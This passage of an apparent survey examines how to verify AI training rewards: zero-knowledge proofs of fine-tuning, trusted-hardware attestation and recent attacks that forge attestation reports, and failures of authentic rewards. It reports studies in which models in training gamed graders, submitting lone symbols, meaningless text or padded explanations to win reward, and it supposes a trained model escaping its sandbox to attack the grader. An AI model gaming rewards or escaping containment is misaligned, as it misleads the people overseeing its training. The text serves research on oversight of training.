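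Early systems proved the training of simple models. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues introduced Kaizen, which could handle a deep neural network. According to Srivastava and colleagues, Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove one update on 16 images for a network with 10 million parameters. With their own method, the trainer and checker repeated a similar update in about 6 seconds, but somebody had to trust the checker. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* reports that another system, zkDL, took less than a second per update for a network of the same size. Kaizen and zkDL used different networks, so their times aren't directly comparable.

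Two systems from 2025 target language models. Both use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so the proof has to cover updates to far fewer weights.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, which now has the name VeriLoRA, divide an update into three phases. The model processes a text, the trainer works out how each additional weight should change, and it applies those changes. Proofs for all three use the sumcheck and lookup methods described for reward models. The tests used one data-centre GPU and updates based on a single text:

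| Model | Parameters | Proving | Making commitments | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 | 3 billion | 122 s | 156 s | 1.87 s |
| OPT | 13 billion | 249 s | 554 s | 3.73 s |

The proof hides the original weights, the additional weights and their changes, the intermediate results, and the training text. The chance that it accepts a false calculation is at most

m × d / |F| + C / |F| + ε

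where m is the number of sumcheck rounds, d is the highest power of any variable, C is the number of values checked against tables, and ε is the chance of breaking the commitments. |F|, the number of possible values in the arithmetic, is about 2²⁵⁴, so the first two terms are tiny.

This bound covers the calculations in the three phases. The trainer picks the text before the first phase, and the published procedure does not prove how. A trainer could use only the examples it liked, or use some twice, and still produce valid proofs.

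*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) makes the choice of training examples verifiable. The trainer first commits to a list of data sources, their licences, the preprocessing, and quotas for how much of the data may be used in each pass. A sampler then selects each batch. Anyone can repeat the selection in public mode, while in private mode a proof shows that the trainer followed the rules without revealing the chosen examples. The system combines the proofs of individual updates into a single certificate for the whole run.

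Proving one update took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds with texts of 2,048 tokens. The final proof was 4 to 6 megabytes and took less than 0.2 seconds to check. The abstract doesn't give the model size, so these times can't be compared fairly with zkLoRA's. The system also replaces some of the model's calculations with approximations that are easier to prove, which raised perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, by 2% to 3%.

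The certificate shows that the released model came from a public starting model, a stated training program and a committed dataset. Like a signature, it can't show whether somebody swapped labels before the developer committed to the dataset.

Developers may also object to what these proofs reveal. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* points out that a proof of training hides the data but not the training procedure, because the checker has to know which procedure the proof covers. For reinforcement learning, the procedure would presumably include how the developer combines rewards and which rollouts it discards, details that companies often keep secret.

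### A usage record for every example

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes a less demanding alternative called FG-Trac. The system logs what happened to each example, including whether the developer used it for training or testing, when, and with which version of the model. It puts the log entries in a Merkle tree and records the root on a blockchain. It doesn't prove that the training was correct.

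FG-Trac also estimates how much each training example influenced a particular prediction. At selected checkpoints c, it calculates

influence of example j on example i = Σ ∇ℓ(θ_c, i) · ∇ℓ(θ_c, j), summed over c

where θ_c stands for the weights at that checkpoint and ∇ℓ(θ_c, i) shows how the loss on example i would respond to small changes in them. A positive result means that learning from j also tends to improve the model's prediction for i. A negative result means that the two examples pull the weights in different directions.

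If someone discovered a false preference label, such a record could show when the model trained on the label and which predictions it probably affected. But the developer's own software writes the log, so a dishonest developer could log one example and train on another, as with the ledger that Xu and colleagues proposed. Chen and colleagues tested FG-Trac on an image network and a system for medical data, not on a language model or reinforcement learning.

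### What changes when training needs rewards

Preference data is the easiest case, because a developer can commit to the comparisons before training starts. The datasets can also be small, so a checker might be able to repeat an entire training run on the 42,500 comparisons that Rando and Tramèr used. Proof systems would need some adaptation, because zkLoRA covers training to predict the next token, and comparing two answers requires a different calculation. Choi and colleagues tested memorization on ordinary text, so it is unclear whether their tests would reveal a swapped label.

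Reinforcement learning with graders has no complete dataset to commit to before training starts. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explains that training reuses a set of prompts, but the model writes new rollouts as it trains. A developer can therefore commit beforehand only to the prompts, reference answers and grader.

Choi and colleagues state that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning for this reason, but they describe an extension for data that arrives in batches, with a new seed for each batch. The extension works only if each batch is large enough that the trainer can't try many versions until one gives a convenient order. In reinforcement learning, the trainer already has the current weights when it collects and scores the rollouts, and it may use each batch of rollouts for only one or a few updates. A random order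 within the batch would therefore do little to stop the trainer from choosing rollouts or scores that move the weights in a particular direction.

A checker could still repeat individual updates by starting from a checkpoint, recalculating the advantages from the recorded rollouts and scores, applying the update and comparing the resulting weights with the trainer's. If the trainer had flipped a large share of the scores, the weights would probably differ clearly, but a few flipped scores among 4,096 might change the weights too little to exceed the tolerance. No published experiment appears to have measured how many false rewards could go undetected at a given tolerance.

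Exact replay would expose even one flipped score that affected the weights, if the checker repeated the right update. But large runs such as *INTELLECT-3* spread training over many machines, which the exact methods don't yet support. A rollout in that run could also contain text from several successive versions of the model, so a checker would need all of those versions to reproduce it.

Even an exact match wouldn't always reveal the original rewards, because different scores can lead to the same update. Under GRPO, for example, scores of 3, 1, 1, 1 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 0. A developer could also record a group of 16 failures as 16 successes without changing the final weights, because neither group contributes anything to the update. The false entries would still mislead anyone who used the record to judge the model's performance.

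To prove a complete GRPO update, a developer would have to show that:

1. the stated version of the model produced the rollouts;
2. the agreed grader or reward model scored them;
3. the trainer discarded rollouts only according to the stated rules;
4. it calculated the advantages correctly;
5. the new weights followed from those advantages.

Existing systems cover some of these steps separately. TOPLOC and a similar check on the grail platform cover the first step within a tolerance, VRMaaS proves most of the second for reward models, and zkLoRA proves something similar to the fifth for ordinary fine-tuning. The fourth is simple arithmetic. No published system appears to combine all five into a proof of a complete GRPO or PPO run. PPO would need additional proofs because it also trains a second network to estimate expected reward.

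Computing time is another obstacle. With zkLoRA's smallest model, proofs and commitments for one text took about 278 seconds. If the time grew in proportion to the number of texts, an update on 4,096 rollouts would take one GPU about 13 days. The *INTELLECT-3* run completed an update of that size in about 25 minutes.

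## What does trusted hardware add, and how has it been broken?

Trusted hardware can supply evidence about a computation with a small fraction of the computing a zero-knowledge proof requires. A developer runs the grader or trainer in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that stops other software on the machine from reading or changing the program's memory. The chip signs a statement of which program it loaded, and nobody has to prove the individual calculations. However, the checker has to trust the chip and its maker. Several attacks since 2025 have shown that the checker also has to trust anyone who can open the server.

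Intel's SGX, an older design, protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Cloud companies offer these machines as "confidential computing", and some of them now include GPUs with similar protection.

### From a loaded program to a signed report

Remote attestation lets a distant checker find out what a chip has loaded. For a grader on a server with Intel's TDX, the steps would be:

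1. The server's software, which the checker doesn't have to trust, creates a virtual machine containing the grader. A trusted Intel component hashes the contents as they load, and this hash is the measurement.
2. The checker sends a rollout to score and a nonce.
3. The grader computes the score, then hashes the rollout and the score.
4. The processor puts these hashes, the nonce and the measurement into a report, and adds a code that only this processor can compute.
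5. Another Intel program on the server confirms the code and signs the report with a key that Intel has certified.
6. The checker verifies the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with the expected value for the agreed grader.

If everything matches, a genuine Intel processor loaded the agreed grader, and that grader reported this score for this rollout. A single report is therefore evidence of origin, integrity, binding and computation. A training program in the same kind of environment could report hashes of the scores it read and the weights it produced, which would support the claim about use. Completeness is harder to show, because the server's owner can discard a report before anyone else sees it.

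A checker needs an expected value to compare the measurement against. If the developer publishes the grader's code, other people can compute that value. If the grader is secret, the checker sees only a hash and needs someone trustworthy to say which program it belongs to.

### What the report leaves out

Attestation shows which code the machine loaded, not whether the code is correct, as the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out. A faulty grader is still faulty inside protected hardware, and every result it produces has a valid signature. Attestation also doesn't detect false inputs, because the report contains an accurate hash of whatever the grader read.

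The measurement is also taken when the program loads, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running program can change what it does without changing the measurement. Graders for programming tasks are especially exposed because they run code that the model wrote. If that code runs in the same virtual machine as the grader and exploits a flaw, it could alter the score, and the chip would still sign the original measurement.

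An attestation report also doesn't show where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that use attestation to identify a server. An attacker could redirect such a connection to a compromised machine without the user noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A trainer that relied on the connection alone might send its rollouts to the wrong machine and accept the scores it returned.

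### Attesting a training run

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) is an early system for attesting machine learning. It uses separate SGX-protected programs to describe a dataset, train a model, test it and run it. Each program signs hashes of its inputs and outputs. A checker can chain these signed hashes to show, for example, that an answer came from a certain model and that the model was trained on a certain dataset. The same kind of chain could link a score to a reward model and the reward model to its preference data.

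Laminator assumes that everything on the developer's machine outside the protected environment may be hostile. The checker has to trust the chip's maker, as well as outside certifiers for anything a computer can't work out, such as where a dataset came from. Duddu and colleagues tested the system on small classifiers of up to 14.7 million parameters, all running entirely on a CPU.

Language models need GPUs, and their datasets are often too large for protected memory. If the data stays on an ordinary disk, the server's owner can let the program hash the genuine dataset and then swap some records before training reads them. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, close this gap by hashing each record at the moment the program reads it. Their system multiplies the results together:

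total = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q

Here dᵢ is the i-th record, h hashes a record and its index to a large number, and q is a 2,048-bit prime. As with the sum that Sentry uses, the order of reading doesn't affect the total, so the trainer can shuffle the data. Including the index in the hash also catches a disk that supplies the wrong record. If the program asks for record 7 and the disk supplies record 12, the program hashes record 12 with index 7, and the total comes out wrong.

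Chantasantitam and colleagues ran this on a server with TDX and one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU that can attest its own configuration. The signed report includes the GPU's statement along with the processor's. With the datasets on disk, the times were:

| Task | Without the system | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
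| Testing Llama 3.1 8B on the MMLU benchmark | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Preparing a small text dataset | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |
| Asking Llama 3.1 8B one question | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Asking it 50 questions in one session | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |

(The paper's own percentages are lower, because it divides the extra time by the longer total. For the single question, it gives 66% instead of 198%.)

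Hashing a record took about 2.4 milliseconds regardless of what the program did with it next, so the relative overhead is small when the program does a lot of work on that record. A single question has a high overhead because the system must first hash the whole 15-gigabyte model, which it does only once for all 50 questions in a session. A reward service would also benefit from covering many scores with one report, because producing a report took about 0.75 seconds in the single-question test. At that rate, 4,096 separate reports would take one machine about 51 minutes even if it never hashed the model again, which is twice as long as a whole update in the *INTELLECT-3* run.

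These figures cover only the overhead of adding measurements and reports, not the overhead of confidential computing itself, because the comparison runs also took place inside TDX with the GPU in its protected mode. The experiments also provide little evidence about large training runs, which need many GPUs at once. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could attest its own share of the data, but they leave proofs of distributed training to future work. They didn't test reinforcement learning either.

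### Which model wrote the score?

Suppose a reward service keeps a large reward model and a small one in the same virtual machine. The measurement covers both, so it stays valid if an attacker makes the small model answer a request meant for the large one. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, November 2026) presents EVOLVE, a system meant to show which operation produced an output.

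EVOLVE changes the program before loading so that a small monitor checks nearly every write to memory. (It skips writes to a program's temporary local variables, which lie elsewhere in memory.) The monitor also checks jumps whose destination the program chooses while running. When a request arrives, the monitor authorises one model and lets only that model's code write to the place that holds the output. It keeps four flags, which record whether:

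- the requested operation started;
- it finished;
- every write to memory obeyed the rules;
- every checked jump obeyed the rules.

The signed report contains the input, the output and the flags, and the checker accepts it only if all four flags are 1. If the low-compute model tries to write the score, the monitor blocks the write and sets the third flag to 0.

On average, a request took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The worst case was 3.73 times as long. Each checked write adds about half a microsecond, so the slowdown is greatest for models that do little calculation between writes. The largest added delay was under two milliseconds.

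The models in these tests were tiny, at most 30 megabytes each, and ran on a CPU. EVOLVE can't yet cover a reward model of ordinary size, because its monitor doesn't detect what a GPU writes to memory. NVIDIA's drivers also need a full operating system, which the present design doesn't support. The developers proved mathematically that the monitor's basic checks follow their specifications, but did not verify the whole monitor. If a bug in the authorised model's code produces a wrong score, all four flags will still be 1.

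### Devices that tap the memory

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules. Trusted hardware encrypts this data, so anyone who taps the connection should learn nothing useful. In 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that got around the encryption with a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built a device called WireTap from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. According to SecurityWeek, it broke the attestation mechanism of Intel's SGX. KU Leuven researchers and British colleagues built another device, Battering RAM, for less than 50 euros and used it to extract protected data from Intel and AMD servers. Both devices worked on DDR4, an older type of memory.

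The Georgia Tech and Purdue group then attacked DDR5 memory, which newer servers use. They disclosed the attack in October 2025, and Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *TEE.fail*. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose status was fully trusted and up to date. With that key, they could sign a false report about any program on any processor without using a protected environment. They also extracted signing keys from a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. The attacker needs control of the server's operating system and access to its memory slots, as Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, but the server's owner has both.

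TEE.fail also undermined attestation for GPUs. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran GPU programs without protection while still passing the checks. PAL\*M relies on the same combination of an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, and its threat model excludes physical attacks.

TEE.fail and Battering RAM exploit the same underlying weakness, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces to deterministic encryption. Under a given key, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks by varying the encryption at every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up this variation on servers to protect up to a terabyte.

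Another attack exploits a different gap, which is that the server versions of these systems keep data secret but can't check whether it is current. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe a device they built that makes some writes to memory disappear, so that the processor later reads an old value as if it were new. The old value could in principle be an earlier score. DDRop affects Intel's TDX and server SGX as well as AMD's SEV-SNP, and on TDX it let the researchers forge attestation reports. Like TEE.fail, it requires control of the server's software as well as the device (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

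### Attacks that need only software

Some recent attacks work without opening the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. A chip derives its attestation keys from this secret, so anyone who has it can presumably sign reports that appear to come from that chip.

In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) showed that an attacker who controls the software managing a server's virtual machines could start SEV-SNP without critical memory protections, then read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. A related attack, Skyfall, exposes protected data, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

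| Attack | Products | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | physical | broke attestation |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | physical | exposed protected data |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | physical, plus the operating system | forged Intel attestations, exposed keys on AMD |
| Attack on EPYC Milan (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | software | exposed the secret behind attestation keys |
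| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and server SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | physical, plus control of the server | replayed old data, forged attestations on TDX |
| Mior (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | software that manages virtual machines | changed protected memory, forged attestations |
| Skyfall (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | control of the host | exposed protected data |

### Why it matters who holds the machine

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail that their products were never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three affected generations of server processor (fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6) and doesn't change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company doesn't plan any mitigations. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory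 encryption of existing processors with an update, so fixing the encryption requires new hardware.

The chipmakers' position is reasonable for the use they had in mind. A bank that rents a protected machine from a large cloud company mainly wants to keep out other customers and hackers. It relies on the company to guard the building, even though it doesn't trust the company's software. *AMD SEV-SNP* lists the physical host among the parties that users must trust.

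The party that has to prove where rewards came from may also control physical access to the hardware. If a developer owns the servers and wants to convince a regulator that nobody altered the scores, its own engineers could attach a device during maintenance, forge attestation reports for a false grader and then remove the device. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace. A volunteer in a distributed run like *INTELLECT-2* would have a similar opportunity, with an unsupervised machine at home. Chuang and colleagues found the same problem in blockchain projects that let anyone with a valid attestation join, wherever their computer is.

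A developer that rents its servers can offer better evidence, because it would need help from someone at the cloud company to reach the memory slots. Trusted hardware is also more useful against the model being trained. The model can't plug in a circuit board, so if it breaks out of its sandbox, it still has to get past the protection around the grader. Attacks like Mior are the greater concern with such a model, because it might be able to use them if it took over the server's management software.

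A key stolen from one Intel server can sign attestation reports for a program running anywhere, so a checker that accepts every genuine Intel processor is only as safe as the least protected of them, even when the operator being checked is honest. Some blockchain projects now require proof that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse protected machines. All these remedies make attestation depend on an organisation's word about where its hardware is and who can touch it.

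### Compared with a zero-knowledge proof

Trusted hardware adds far less overhead than cryptographic proofs. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, attesting a fine-tuning run on about 52,000 examples added less than four minutes for a model with 8 billion parameters. zkLoRA took longer than that for the proofs and commitments on a single text, with a smaller model. Even for logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, the EVOLVE paper cites proofs that took 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training itself. The hardware figure leaves out the overhead of confidential computing, but that would have to be enormous to close the gap.

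The trusted base is much larger than for a zero-knowledge proof, though. With SEV-SNP, for example, it includes AMD's chip design and manufacturing, its firmware, the security of its root keys, the service that distributes its certificates, and everyone with physical access to the server. A zero-knowledge proof depends on mathematical assumptions and the software that checks it, regardless of who owns the computer that produced it. Proofs are therefore better for convincing a sceptical outsider, at least when the developer's computation is small enough to prove.

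A stolen attestation key, like any stolen signing key, casts doubt on honest reports as well as forged ones. Most proofs have no such key, although VRMaaS has a similar weak point in the secret number used to generate its public parameters.

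## What can go wrong when a reward is authentic and unaltered?

A training run can satisfy all six claims and still teach a model the wrong thing. A model can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes without tampering with the grader, and authorised labellers can be careless, biased or bribed, or can secretly use a chatbot to do their labelling.

### The more accurate grader that failed

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied graders for mathematics, starting with programs that compare answers by fixed rules. More than 99% of the answers these programs passed were correct, but the programs also rejected 14% of correct answers on average. For example, a rule may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes".

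To recover those answers, they had a small language model recheck everything the rules rejected, much as the *INTELLECT-3* grader did. They used this combined grader to train a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. When an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model did the rechecking, the trained model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rules alone.

The small grader then received extra training in judging answers. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it passed 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%. Of the answers it passed, 73% were correct, up from 68%, so anyone choosing a grader by accuracy would have picked the new version.

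To check whether the training rewards were accurate, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o score the model's answers. This reference reward stayed close to the training reward for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward rose sharply, but the reference reward did not rise with it and fell steeply towards the end. The model had learned to submit a single symbol or long meaningless text, which the grader marked as correct. At its best checkpoint, the model scored 55.6%, barely better than with rules alone, and the training run eventually collapsed.

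GPT-4o can also make mistakes, though its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators on 1,000 ordinary examples. The gap here hardly depends on fine judgement, because a lone symbol plainly doesn't answer a mathematics question.

Accuracy on a fixed test set therefore didn't predict the failure. Huang and colleagues recommend also testing graders on deliberately worthless answers. They tried 13 kinds, including lone symbols and opening phrases that assert the answer is right. The table shows how often three of their graders passed two of these kinds:

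| Model used as grader | Passed misleading phrases | Passed lone symbols | Result when used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, off the shelf | 21.7% | 23.6% | no reward hacking seen |
| The same model after extra training | 35.0% | 29.5% | reward hacking after about 450 iterations |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.2% | no reward hacking seen |

The off-the-shelf grader was easy to fool, but the model in training never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. If so, a grader that works well today could fail when training a stronger model, even if the grader's code and weights stay the same.

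xVerify-3B gives a verdict directly, whereas the other two write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that an answer can steer this written reasoning towards a wrong verdict. During training with xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. They recommend graders of this type, although they tested only one of them in training.

### A task with a computable true reward

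Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which they didn't need another model as the reference. A program called a gate allows or blocks an action by an AI agent, based on ten features such as the tool, the target and the user's role. There are 124,416 possible combinations of features, few enough for a computer to work out exactly which features settle each decision. The model in training has to explain a decision by citing the features behind it. Its true reward is

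true reward = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the cited features that matter and R is the share of the necessary features that the model cites. (The full formula also subtracts penalties for explanations that are too long or name the wrong decision.)

The sufficiency grader, one of the flawed graders tested, checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. If three features settle it and the model cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, P is 3/8, R is 1 and the true reward is 0.55. The sufficiency grader still gives the full score, because extra features never make an explanation less sufficient.

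Before this training, the model's true reward was 0.731. After 150 updates with the true reward, that figure rose to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. With the sufficiency grader, the grader's score ended at 0.940 on 96 held-out episodes, while the true reward fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, and the average number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 during training. In a second run, the true reward ended lower, at 0.639.

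Other flaws had different effects:

| What the grader did | True reward after training | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scored explanations exactly | 0.838 and 0.905 | improvement |
| Checked only that the cited features were sufficient | 0.667 and 0.639 | padding |
| Ignored irrelevant features (P) and scored only R | 0.692 | padding |
| Checked only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 | no learning in 137 of 150 updates |
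| Misread each feature 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 | weaker learning signal |
| Used a copy of the gate with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 | no clear harm |
| Had a language model identify the cited features | 0.865 | no clear harm |

Provenance checks should catch outdated programs like the grader with the missing rule, but that grader did no clear harm. The sufficiency grader made the model worse and would have passed every such check.

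Arunkumar and colleagues explain the difference by how each grader ranks explanations. The outdated grader often gave the wrong score but usually still put better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO-style training depends mostly on the ranking. They define a grader's selection error as the chance that it gives the worse of two explanations a higher score, counting ties as half. They also check whether the grader scores explanations too high or too low on average. Developers can measure both before training. In the original runs, the loss in true reward roughly followed

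loss ≈ β × s × u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of updates in which the rollouts' scores differed, so that the model could learn from them. A short trial run gives an estimate of u. The constant β was 1.81 for graders that scored too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, the predicted loss is 0.22 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. Graders that score too high do more harm because the model can find a bad habit that pays, such as padding, and keep doing more of it.

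Arunkumar and colleagues fitted this formula after the original runs, and its constants no longer fit when they repeated the work with different software and models. The sufficiency grader still reduced the true reward in all ten repeat runs, but by 0.017 to 0.096 instead of 0.218, and only seven of the losses exceeded two standard errors. A developer can therefore use the measurements to identify a dangerous grader, but not to predict how much harm it will do. No model in these experiments had more than 4 billion parameters.

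Ordinary test scores can hide the damage. When the researchers tested their models on gates adapted from real security policies, the padding model had the highest overall score because citing nearly everything happened to raise scores on that test.

### Authorised labellers, unreliable labels

Human preferences can't be checked against an exact answer, so researchers usually measure how often labellers agree. In *TaP* (2025), people compared pairs of answers and agreed almost 80% of the time. If every pair had one right choice and labellers made mistakes independently, 80% agreement would mean each labeller was wrong about 11% of the time.

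But disagreement isn't always a mistake. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) found that experts who judged the safety of AI answers disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies. Averaging their scores may produce a number that represents no expert's view.

People's own ratings are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person in two public datasets. In PRISM, the typical labeller's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs. In PluriHarms, they differed that much on about a third. Some of these gaps may reflect real differences between the prompts.

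Some paid labellers don't make the judgements themselves. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. Their instructions forbid using AI, but two of the three said contractors had lost their jobs for doing so, and one had been fired for it. A fourth contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, described choosing answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst one. These interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

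Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, studied a related group, paid survey respondents. They surveyed 250 people about privacy in July and August 2025 and looked for signs of chatbot use, such as pasted text. The suspected rate ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm who had used a chatbot, and respondents to a five-minute survey may behave differently from contractors who label answers for a living. The range still suggests that chatbot use among labellers depends heavily on where a developer recruits them. When the researchers asked a separate group on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign of it.

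Chatbot use is probably harder to detect in preference labels than in surveys, because a labeller who only clicks on the better answer leaves no text to examine. Agreement checks may not catch it either. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, so a labeller who copies a chatbot's choices could look unusually reliable. Copied choices are also riskier for training than careless clicks, because errors from the same chatbot would tend to point in the same direction.

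The person using an authorised account may not be authorised. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI-training work. A buyer's labels, and any signatures on them, would carry the original owner's identity. Banning an account may not keep out the person who used it. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reports that contractors for the data company Scale AI flooded a project for Google with gibberish and chatbot text in 2023 and 2024. Some who were caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

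Feedback can mislead even when it is sincere. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. One of several changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers (quoted in Willison, 2025). Proof that each rating came from a real user would not have helped.

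### Does provenance miss the main problem?

None of these failures required anyone to forge, alter or replay a score. They support a serious objection to work on reward provenance, which is that a developer with a limited budget might do better to spend it on testing graders and supervising labellers than on signing their output.

The objection holds for the failures researchers have measured. But a developer without tamper-evident records may never find out that somebody altered a reward, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that tampering is rare. Insiders sometimes sabotage training, as the intern at ByteDance did.

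Supporters of provenance can also reply that good records help with honest mistakes. If a model turns out badly, its developer could use a trustworthy record to trace a bad reward to its source, recompute the reward and identify the models that need retraining. The evidence for these three benefits varies.

#### Tracing a bad reward

The clearest example of tracing is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the release of GPT-5.1, the company found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and the company found it concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins.

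They then compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. The habit of mentioning creatures had also spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions.

This case shows that records of rollouts and rewards can reveal the source of a problem. The investigators could single out the Nerdy reward because they could examine it separately from the others, so a log of only the final combined score would have been less useful. But users and employees noticed the odd behaviour before the records revealed its source, and they might have missed a subtler habit. OpenAI's account doesn't mention signatures or tamper-evident logs. Ordinary records were enough because the company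 was investigating its own training and had no reason to suspect that anyone had altered them.

#### Recomputing it

Rerunning a flawed grader reproduces the same wrong score, so recomputing helps with an honest mistake only if the developer has a better grader for comparison. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the better grader, and Arunkumar and colleagues scored every rollout with both the exact grader and the flawed one. Both experiments show that rescoring can expose reward hacking, but neither needed signed records because the researchers controlled the whole process. For a human label, a developer can only ask somebody else to judge the same pair.

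#### Finding the models to retrain

The evidence is weakest for this benefit. Maruseac describes how GUAC could list affected models, but does not report a case in which a developer used it to repair a model after finding bad rewards.

The goblin investigation shows why such a list might come too late. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause. The company dealt with the habit in its coding tool, Codex, by adding an instruction to the model's prompt.

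The list could also be hard to compile. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet a search of its fine-tuning data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. OpenAI explains that developers can reuse a model's rollouts as training data, which carries a rewarded habit into later training. A record that linked each model only to its own rewards would miss this influence, so the record would also have to show which earlier model wrote each training example and which rewards had shaped that model.

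#### What signatures would add

The case for signing these records is strongest when an investigator depends on someone else's account. For example, a developer that suspects a labelling company of delivering chatbot output may not want to rely on records that the company can rewrite. The closest experimental support comes from Ghosh's signed records, which revealed cheating that left no trace in the final files. However, those experiments tested finished models and did not investigate a training run that had gone wrong.

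Provenance could also make tests of graders more useful. Measurements like selection error don't apply if the training run loads a different grader or version from the one tested. A signed record identifying the grader version that produced each score would let a developer check for this.
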